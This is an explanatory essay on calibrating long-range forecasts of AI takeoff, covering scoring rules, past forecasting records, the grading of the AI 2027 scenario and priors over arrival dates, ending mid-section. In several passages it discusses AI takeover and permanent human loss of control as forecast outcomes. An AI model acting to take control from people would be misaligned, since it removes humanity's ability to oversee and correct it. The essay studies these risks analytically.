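# Calibrating long-range forecasts of AI takeoff and its outcomes for people

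## What is being forecast, and what it means to be calibrated about it

Forecasts of AI takeoff are estimates of when artificial intelligence will match skilled people at most intellectual work, how quickly it will then surpass them, and how this will affect people. Some AI companies, governments and charities plan around these forecasts. The forecasts extend years or decades ahead and concern an event with no close precedent, and well-informed people disagree widely about them.

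A full forecast covers when advanced AI arrives, how fast takeoff is, whether the systems do what people intend, how governments and companies respond, and how people fare in the end. The answer to each of these changes the probabilities for the next.

Forecasters use the word *timelines* for forecasts of when AI will reach a named level of capability. The most common such level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary enough that two forecasts of "AGI" may concern different things. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see plainly from below but struggle to locate once the mist thickens. Other forecasters prefer narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives dates for an Automated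 Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools, and for superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, says the classic measure of its speed is the time from AGI to superintelligence. She finds both terms hard to define precisely and suggests a measure based on progress in the physical world. It counts how many years of progress, at the old pace, fields such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. She suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect AGI soon, followed by a very slow takeoff. If so, people can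 agree about timelines and still disagree greatly about what follows. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues against a fast takeoff.

The later links depend on the earlier ones. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Because of this dependence, many of the figures in this field are *conditional forecasts*, probabilities given that something else holds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A reader who repeats the 2027 date without that condition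 is stating a different forecast, probably with an earlier date than they would give if they allowed for a slowdown.

### The outcomes that one headline figure mixes

People in the field often reduce the whole chain to one number, p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, though speakers differ on what counts as one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several of these numbers after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views. The table lists some of them alongside two medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and one from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

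| Who | Probability | Of what | By when, and on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (Axios) | over 10% | human extinction | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer (Axios) | 10–20% | human extinction | no date reported |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (Axios) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date reported |
| AI researchers, median (AI Impacts) | 5% (10% in one wording) | extinction or something similar | varied with the wording |
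| AI experts, median (Forecasting Research Institute) | 5% | an AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | by 2050, if AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
| AI experts, median (Forecasting Research Institute) | 62% | an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | by the end of 2050 |

The last two rows come from the same panel in the same weeks, so the gap between 5% and 62% mostly reflects the different events being forecast. In the researcher survey, AI Impacts found similar answers across four versions of its question, but all four concerned something close to extinction, so the similarity is weak evidence that wording matters little.

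It helps to distinguish at least four outcomes. Extinction means that no humans remain. Permanent loss of control, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe it in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, means that humanity has lost all meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may still be alive and materially prosperous. They treat irreversible collapse, in which survivors can never rebuild, as a further endpoint. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves the term "strict" loss of control for harm that nobody can contain or reverse, and puts recoverable episodes in a milder category.

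Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, has distinguished loss of control from death. Axios quotes him as saying he expects people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence without better alignment, and that most people "could die" if that happened. His view that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is therefore a claim about control and gives no date for extinction.

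Another bad outcome is that AI does what its owners want, but only a few people own it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats the concentration of power as a separate challenge from AI takeover. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Most definitions of doom would exclude this outcome, even though it would be a serious loss.

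The remaining outcome is broad benefit, in which most people end up better off and keep a say in their future. A p(doom) gives no direct information about the probability of broad benefit. As an illustration, a forecaster might assign 5% to extinction, 10% to permanent loss of control with survivors, 10% to lasting rule by a small group, 55% to broad benefit and 20% to anything else. This person could honestly give a p(doom) of 5%, 15% or 25%, depending on which of the first three outcomes they count as doom.

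### Credence, calibration and scores

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20% chance each, about a fifth of them happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so a forecast of a 20% chance of rain may have been a good one even if it rains.

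To compare forecasters, researchers turn each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the probability f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over all the forecasts. The *logarithmic score* is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better on both. For one forecast of 90%:

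| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |
| The event does not happen | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 |

For comparison, someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens.

Both scores are what statisticians call proper, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster's true credence is q and the stated probability is f, the expected Brier score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when f equals q. A forecaster who believes 90% and says so has an expected score of 0.09. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging to 80% worsens it to 0.10.

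The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge at extreme probabilities. A Brier score can never exceed 1, while a forecast of 0% for something that then happens has an infinite logarithmic penalty. This matters for catastrophes, where much of the argument is over small probabilities. Suppose a disaster strikes after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.98 and 0.9998, although the second probability was a hundred times smaller. Their logarithmic scores are 4.61 and 9.21. For this reason, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, who scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recommend the logarithmic score for anyone who wants forecasters not to miss cataclysms.

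A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell nobody anything. Imagine a town where it rains on 20 days out of 100 (the numbers are illustrative). One forecaster says 20% every morning. It rains on a fifth of those days, so the calibration is flawless, yet no listener learns when to carry an umbrella. A rival says 60% on 20 of the days, 12 of which turn out wet, and 10% on the other 80, 8 of which turn out wet. The rival is just as well calibrated and far more useful, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. The name for this ability is *resolution*, and it enters the Brier score through a standard identity:

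Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty here depends only on how often the event happens, so in this town it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both forecasters. The forecaster who repeats the base rate (the event's overall frequency) has zero calibration error and zero resolution, and so scores 0.16. The rival has a resolution of 0.04, which lowers the score to 0.12.

A forecaster could likewise be calibrated but uninformative by answering every question of the form "will AI do this by next year?" with the share of past questions that came true. Forecasters can't do even that for takeoff, because there is no past record from which to take a base rate.

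### From a yearly risk to a cumulative one

Long-range forecasts often start from a risk per year. If the risk is p in each year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − p)^T. The chance that the event happens at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. The chance of a century without war is 0.99^100, or about 36.6%, so the chance of at least one war is about 63.4%.

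People make two common mistakes when converting a 1% yearly risk into a risk for the century. Some add the yearly risks and get 100%, but the same method would give an impossible 200% for two centuries. Adding is nearly accurate over short spans, since five years at 1% gives a total risk of 4.9% and adding gives 5%. Others in effect average the years and leave the century's risk at 1%, which is far too low. Averaging is the more dangerous mistake in a discussion of catastrophe, because it makes a risk that builds up over decades look negligible.

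The formula holds only if the yearly risk stays the same and each year is independent of the others. Neither is likely for AI, where the danger may cluster around the years of takeoff. When the risk varies, the forecaster has to multiply the separate yearly chances of safety, each one given that the earlier years went well, and subtract the product from 1. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures show the difference. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The first two figures fit a steady risk of about 0.2% a year. Carried on to 2100, that rate would give about 14%, so the experts' 10% implies that the yearly risk roughly halves after mid-century. (The three medians may belong to different people, so this is only a rough reading.)

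### Judging a forecast of something that happens at most once

Takeoff, if it happens, will happen once, so nobody can measure a forecaster's calibration on it. Someone who gives it a 20% chance within ten years will get a Brier score of 0.64 if it happens in that time and 0.04 if it doesn't, and neither score can show whether 20% was the right number. Adding more forecasters doesn't help much, because they all face the same event. Forecasts of extinction also couldn't be scored if it happened, because nobody would be left to score them.

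In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Hinton says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". He is right that the estimates aren't based on observed frequencies. But there are indirect ways to check them, so we needn't treat them all as equally good.

One way to check long-range forecasters is to score them on related questions that resolve sooner. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, which anyone can check in four years. Such questions need exact wording. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting an initial release because the company had already released them. Success on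 short-range questions is also only partial evidence about long-range ones, since the skill may not carry over.

Forecasts can also be checked for coherence, without waiting for outcomes. A forecaster's probability that something happens by 2050 can't be lower than their probability that it happens by 2030. Extinction can't be likelier than "extinction or permanent loss of control". An overall probability has to lie between the lowest and highest conditional ones, so someone who gives a catastrophe 1% if progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid and something in between otherwise can't hold 8% overall. Failing these checks shows that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but passing them doesn't show that the numbers are right, since someone could coherently give every bad outcome a probability of zero.

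A forecaster who writes out the steps of an argument, as Joe Carlsmith did for power-seeking AI, lets critics say which step they reject. Evidence that others can inspect is just as important, but the field sometimes lacks it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues built their November forecasts on METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress now runs at about twice its historical rate. Outsiders can check how they reasoned from that estimate, but can check much less of the evidence behind it.

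Judging a method also means asking what kind of doubt its stated range covers. Suppose a traveller estimates the time for a 60-mile drive to an airport by dividing distance by speed. The drive takes 60 minutes at 60 miles an hour and 90 minutes at 40. Doubt about the speed is *parameter uncertainty*, which is doubt about the values to put into a model whose form one takes as given. But a bridge may be closed, and the calculation doesn't account for that. This is *structural uncertainty*, which is doubt about whether the model has the right form or leaves out something that matters. A traveller who allows 95 minutes has covered every speed between 40 and 60, but could still miss the plane if a bridge is closed.

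AI forecasters face the same problem. The AI Futures Project's model originally dated the arrival of the Automated Coder using *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model treated the horizon an Automated Coder would need as a parameter. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that perhaps no finite horizon would be long enough, in which case considering a wider range of horizons would not fix the problem. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The dates moved only slightly, and the team became somewhat more confident. But all three methods feed the same larger model, so a fault elsewhere in it would affect them all.

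## What the record of past forecasts shows

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeoff, but people have made long-range forecasts about other things for decades, and enough of these can now be checked to give some idea of how accurate they tend to be. The record of forecasts about AI is shorter, and its best-documented part begins in 2022.

### Why most old forecasts teach little

Luke Muehlhauser searched for forecasts of ten years or more that had been scored for accuracy, to learn how far a charitable funder should rely on its own long-range forecasts. His 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives seven reasons why he learned little.

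Vague wording makes some past forecasts hard to check. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could beat people at chess but do nothing else would count. If it would, the forecast came true, because IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion by then; otherwise, it probably failed. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Some precise forecasts are still hard to check because nobody collected the right figures. The researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned found counts only for other years when they checked a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000.

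Past forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so we usually can't check their calibration. Most old forecasting exercises also lack a baseline, such as a simple rule or a poll of educated people, so a reader can't tell how hard the forecasts were. A forecaster can build a good record by predicting only near-certainties, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion.

His remaining reasons concern how people ran the exercises. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate when nobody planned to check their forecasts, few studies could show why some people did better than others, and the questions often differed from the ones a funder asks today. Better record-keeping would not fix this last problem, which is serious for takeoff because none of the old forecasts were about anything much like it.

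### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Muehlhauser knew of one set of long-range forecasts that avoided most of these faults, which Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Most of its 25-year questions were not due until 2022, but Tetlock and colleagues have since scored the forecasts.

The groups were small. In 1988, 13 people took part, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. In 1997, 34 took part, including 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. Each person estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power, confirmed by a verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the probability that various countries' borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

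Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every case the same probability of change, equal to how often change happened over the forecast period. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so beating this rule is impressive. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Always "no change" | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
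|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation, all periods | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Nuclear proliferation, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, all periods | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.092 | 0.097 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The proliferation experts did well. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists did no better than anyone else. Everyone's error grew with the length of the forecast, by about 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 a year on proliferation. Error therefore grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders, but because both rates are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7.

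Tetlock and colleagues plausibly suggest that the difference arises because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics that changes borders. Takeoff depends on both engineering and politics. If their explanation is right, expertise might help more with questions such as how much computing power a company can build than with how governments will react.

But this evidence only weakly supports long-range forecasting in general. All the "yes" outcomes on the nuclear questions came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects, very unlike a fast takeoff, to give forecasters a fair chance. They attributed any predictability they found to easy questions in a placid period of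 history.

A steady 10% risk per five years compounds to 41% over 25 years, since 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave lower figures for longer periods than this formula implies. A forecaster who starts from a near-term estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe and adjusts it upwards by feel may well make the same mistake.

The other result concerns nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated what the scores would have been if nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The experts' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. When no disaster occurs, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability score best, whether or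 not that probability was right. The same will be true of forecasts of AI catastrophe for as long as none occurs.

### Futurists and their hit rates

Predictions of new technology resemble AI forecasts more closely than predictions about borders do. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, reports how past predictions scored in a review he asked the firm Arb Research to do. Arb went through about a third of the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and collected every prediction it could find. Karnofsky picked these writers because they are famous for their stories, so their fame doesn't depend on having been right. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The scorers labeled a prediction "difficult" if they thought it went beyond the trend of the time or was unusually detailed.

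| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, of those right or wrong | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky calls the three writers' overall record mediocre but far from hopeless. He adds that current forecasts of advanced AI should do better because they involve much more work. This is plausible, but scoring the older forecasts can't test it.

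Professional futurists have a similar hit rate. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. They rated the pervasive use of computers in business among the best forecasts and human hibernation for months or years among the worst. Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90–95% of the list to come true.

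If so, past forecasters were badly overconfident. Someone who gives 90% to each of 100 forecasts, 45 of which come true, gets a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors. Karnofsky replies that whether past forecasters were overconfident is a separate question from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He thinks the answer to both is yes. The distinction matters for AI because forecasters can correct overconfidence by widening their ranges and lowering their stated probabilities, but this would not help if their forecasts contained no information.

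It is unclear how much information these forecasts contained, because a hit rate depends heavily on which predictions a person chooses to make. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions for the following year. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed, for a hit rate of 48%. Kahn and Wiener got nearly the same share right when predicting 33 years ahead. Since the distant future should be harder to predict than next year, the similarity probably reflects how people choose their predictions. People who publish lists of predictions likely avoid those that are almost certain to come true or to fail, and so tend to get about half right at any distance.

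Hit rates also depend on who does the scoring. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil have credited him with 86% accuracy, but Dan Luu checked the list behind that claim and put the figure at 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. In one, the predictions about 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong. In the other, the predictions about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right. *Assessing Kurzweil*, the volunteer scoring of the 2009 predictions, concludes that he is an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging his own record.

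Luu scored other well-known futurists almost as harshly, with 3% for Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. In Luu's view, the weak forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject and rarely studied their past mistakes, while the better ones knew a single field deeply. But Luu picked the better ones from memory and could easily have chosen people who fit the pattern. The point about exponential growth still deserves some weight, because many arguments for a fast takeoff extend an exponential trend or predict that it will steepen. Kurzweil did both, and Luu reports that in 2001 Kurzweil expected that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

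Most of these records also provide little evidence about timing, which a forecast of AI timelines most needs to get right. The three science-fiction writers seldom gave dates, so Arb usually had to use the writer's average forecast horizon instead. Of the predictions that proved clearly right or wrong, only 18 were difficult, concerned technology and had a definite date. Eleven of those 18 came true, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

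### How forecasts of AI have done since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast both near-term events and the risk of catastrophe by 2100. They included 80 superforecasters (people with top records on short-range forecasting questions) and 89 experts. The tournament avoided most of the faults on Muehlhauser's list because the questions were precise, the participants gave probabilities, and the organisers rewarded accuracy and could compare the results with baselines.

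By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
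| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every line, and each line favours their view of AI by a factor of two to four. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the evidence would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

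Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Adjusting the hydrogen forecasts to correct for the underestimation seen in AI would have made them less accurate.

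Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change algorithm can hardly have done well on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply, so its good overall result mainly reflects the other questions. The success of these algorithms doesn't show that they would forecast takeoff well, because the first will always miss an abrupt change and the second will miss any acceleration that isn't already in the data.

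The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on long-range risk to trust. They found no correlation between accuracy and concern about catastrophe by 2100, so neither optimists nor pessimists can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. This is a weak test, though, because only 38 questions had resolved and few of them concerned AI. The next large group resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

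The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Later forecasters had seen much more of what language models could do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluates survey forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people made about a year ahead. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

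A group more enthusiastic about AI than the tournament's participants made fairly good median forecasts for benchmarks over one year. They predicted a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research tasks, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and too low for computer use (60%, 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62%, 82%). Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate benchmark progress, since this group mostly did not, although the tournament's participants did over three years.

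The survey respondents' forecasts about the wider world were worse. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of this gap came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI estimates that even with the right one, the fastest growth rate respondents commonly assumed would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence reports a similar pattern in one participant's own answers, which were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

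In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on short-range forecasts as people who expected them later, which is a second reason to doubt that short-range accuracy can settle long-range disputes. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect rapid progress on them and still think AGI is decades away.

### Grading a scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which a leading company automates its programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The story contains many numbers, which the project can compare with actual events. For each number, it estimates a pace, where 1 means events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

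AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave the first results, finding that quantitative measures had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The authors judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. One exception was the leading company's advantage over its American rivals, which they had predicted would be three to nine months and now estimate at zero to two months.

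In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the actual pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. At least part of the increase came from dropping some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the slow ones. The method of averaging matters just as much. In the first grading, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%, depending on whether the team used the mean or the median. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which was growing nearly on schedule, and the team preferred not to let them dominate.

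Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace converts the pace into a date. An event that *AI 2027* put 20 months after publication would take about 31 months at a pace of 65% (20 ÷ 0.65) and about 22 months at 90% (20 ÷ 0.9). At 65%, the scenario's year of takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects growth in computing power and staff to slow.

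Making checkable predictions and publishing the misses deserves credit. But the grading covers only the run-up to takeoff. The most important part of the scenario, in which AI greatly speeds up its own development, is set at dates that haven't arrived yet. Dividing by the pace assumes that a scenario that ran at 65% before takeoff will run at 65% during it, and there is no good reason to expect this. If AI progress strongly accelerates further AI research, a small error in estimating that feedback could change the length of takeoff several times over. If the feedback is weak, the fast part may never happen.

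The scenario greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up the research that improves AI software, which is the measure closest to that feedback. The authors have since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the time they wrote the scenario. By their revised figures, AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally thought it was when they wrote the scenario. They also graded the scenario themselves and didn't compare it with a baseline, such as a simple extension of 2024's trends. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the scenario's match with reality comes from its particular view of AI.

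The grading also can't measure calibration, because a scenario is a single path with no probabilities attached to its steps. It provides almost no evidence about how people will fare, either. The mid-2026 grading did cover some predictions about how people and governments respond. The scenario's largest miss was on public attention to AI, which had grown much less than predicted. The team also concluded that China had probably not merged its AI companies' efforts into one national project, as the scenario predicted it would by then.

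### What carries over to takeoff

The underestimates of AI benchmark performance should raise a forecaster's probability of an early takeoff if the forecaster's long-range view rests on the same assumption of slow progress that produced those short-range forecasts. How much it should rise depends on how strongly benchmark performance and takeoff are connected.

An example with invented numbers shows how new evidence changes a forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress is on a fast path and a 70% chance that it is on a slow one. They give takeoff within 20 years a 60% chance on the fast path and a 30% chance on the slow path, so their overall probability is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 39%. Then benchmark scores come in that were 25% likely on the fast path and 10% likely on the slow one. Because the scores were 2.5 times as likely on the fast path, the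 odds of that path rise from 30:70 to 75:70, a probability of about 52%. The probability of takeoff within 20 years becomes 0.52 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.3, or about 46%.

A large surprise about benchmarks moves the long-range forecast by only seven percentage points, because takeoff remains very uncertain even on the fast path. The forecast wouldn't have moved at all if the forecaster had thought takeoff equally likely on both paths, perhaps because they expected it to depend on some other obstacle. A large shift requires a separate reason to believe that fast benchmark progress makes takeoff much more likely, because the record of benchmark forecasts can't provide one.

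Correcting today's forecasts for past errors can also count the same evidence twice. Someone forecasting today already knows about the Olympiad gold medals and has presumably allowed for them. A further correction because forecasters in 2022 underestimated the pace of progress would be justified only if today's forecasters are still making the same mistake. The 2025 survey suggests that people who follow AI closely were no longer making it on most benchmarks, though the survey covers only one year. The correction is more reasonable for someone who still relies on estimates from 2022, including the tournament's.

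There is even less reason to expect forecasts of social outcomes to be wrong in the same direction as benchmark forecasts. A benchmark usually consists of tidy tasks with a clear score. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the score of 1 that matches human experts on RE-Bench. But Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks give quick feedback and rarely run in parallel, while real AI research involves many people and millions of lines of code. Passing the experts on the test therefore doesn't mean that AI can do their jobs. For AI to change people's lives, companies also have to adopt it, customers have to pay for it, and governments have to allow it or fail to stop it. Each of these can happen faster or slower than progress on benchmarks.

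The errors in the 2025 survey went in both directions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is evidence against this, since it grew almost fivefold in a year and exceeded even enthusiasts' forecasts. Public concern about technology hardly changed. A forecaster could not have guessed both results from benchmark scores alone, and no single correction for "underestimating AI" would have improved both forecasts.

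A forecast of a bad outcome for people needs at least two numbers, the probability of takeoff and the probability that it goes badly if it happens. Surprising benchmark results are mainly evidence about the first. Suppose the forecaster in the example gives a 20% chance that takeoff, if it comes within 20 years, ends in people permanently losing control. The benchmark results then raise the overall probability of that outcome from about 8% to about 9%. Doubling the 20% as well would raise it to about 18%, but that would require evidence about how well people can control advanced AI and how governments would respond to it. The long-range record is least encouraging on political questions like the second, since even the specialists in border disputes did no better than other educated forecasters.

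## Setting a distribution over arrival dates

A forecast of takeoff starts from the date advanced AI arrives. Nobody knows that date, so forecasters use a probability distribution, which gives the chance that advanced AI will have arrived by each future year. They can build it by starting from a prior, meaning what a person would believe before studying AI itself, and then adjusting for evidence about AI progress. They can also ask many well-informed people.

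### Priors that use very little evidence

The simplest prior gives AGI a fixed chance p of arriving each year. At 2% a year, the median wait is about 34 years. The chance for the next year stays at 2% however many years pass without AGI, because the forecaster has assumed that p is already known.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* applies when p is unknown. It initially treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2).

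Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies this rule to AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. AI research began in 1956, so he counts 64 years of failure by 2020. The chance of success in the following year is therefore 1/66, or about 1.5%. The chance of 16 more years of failure is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

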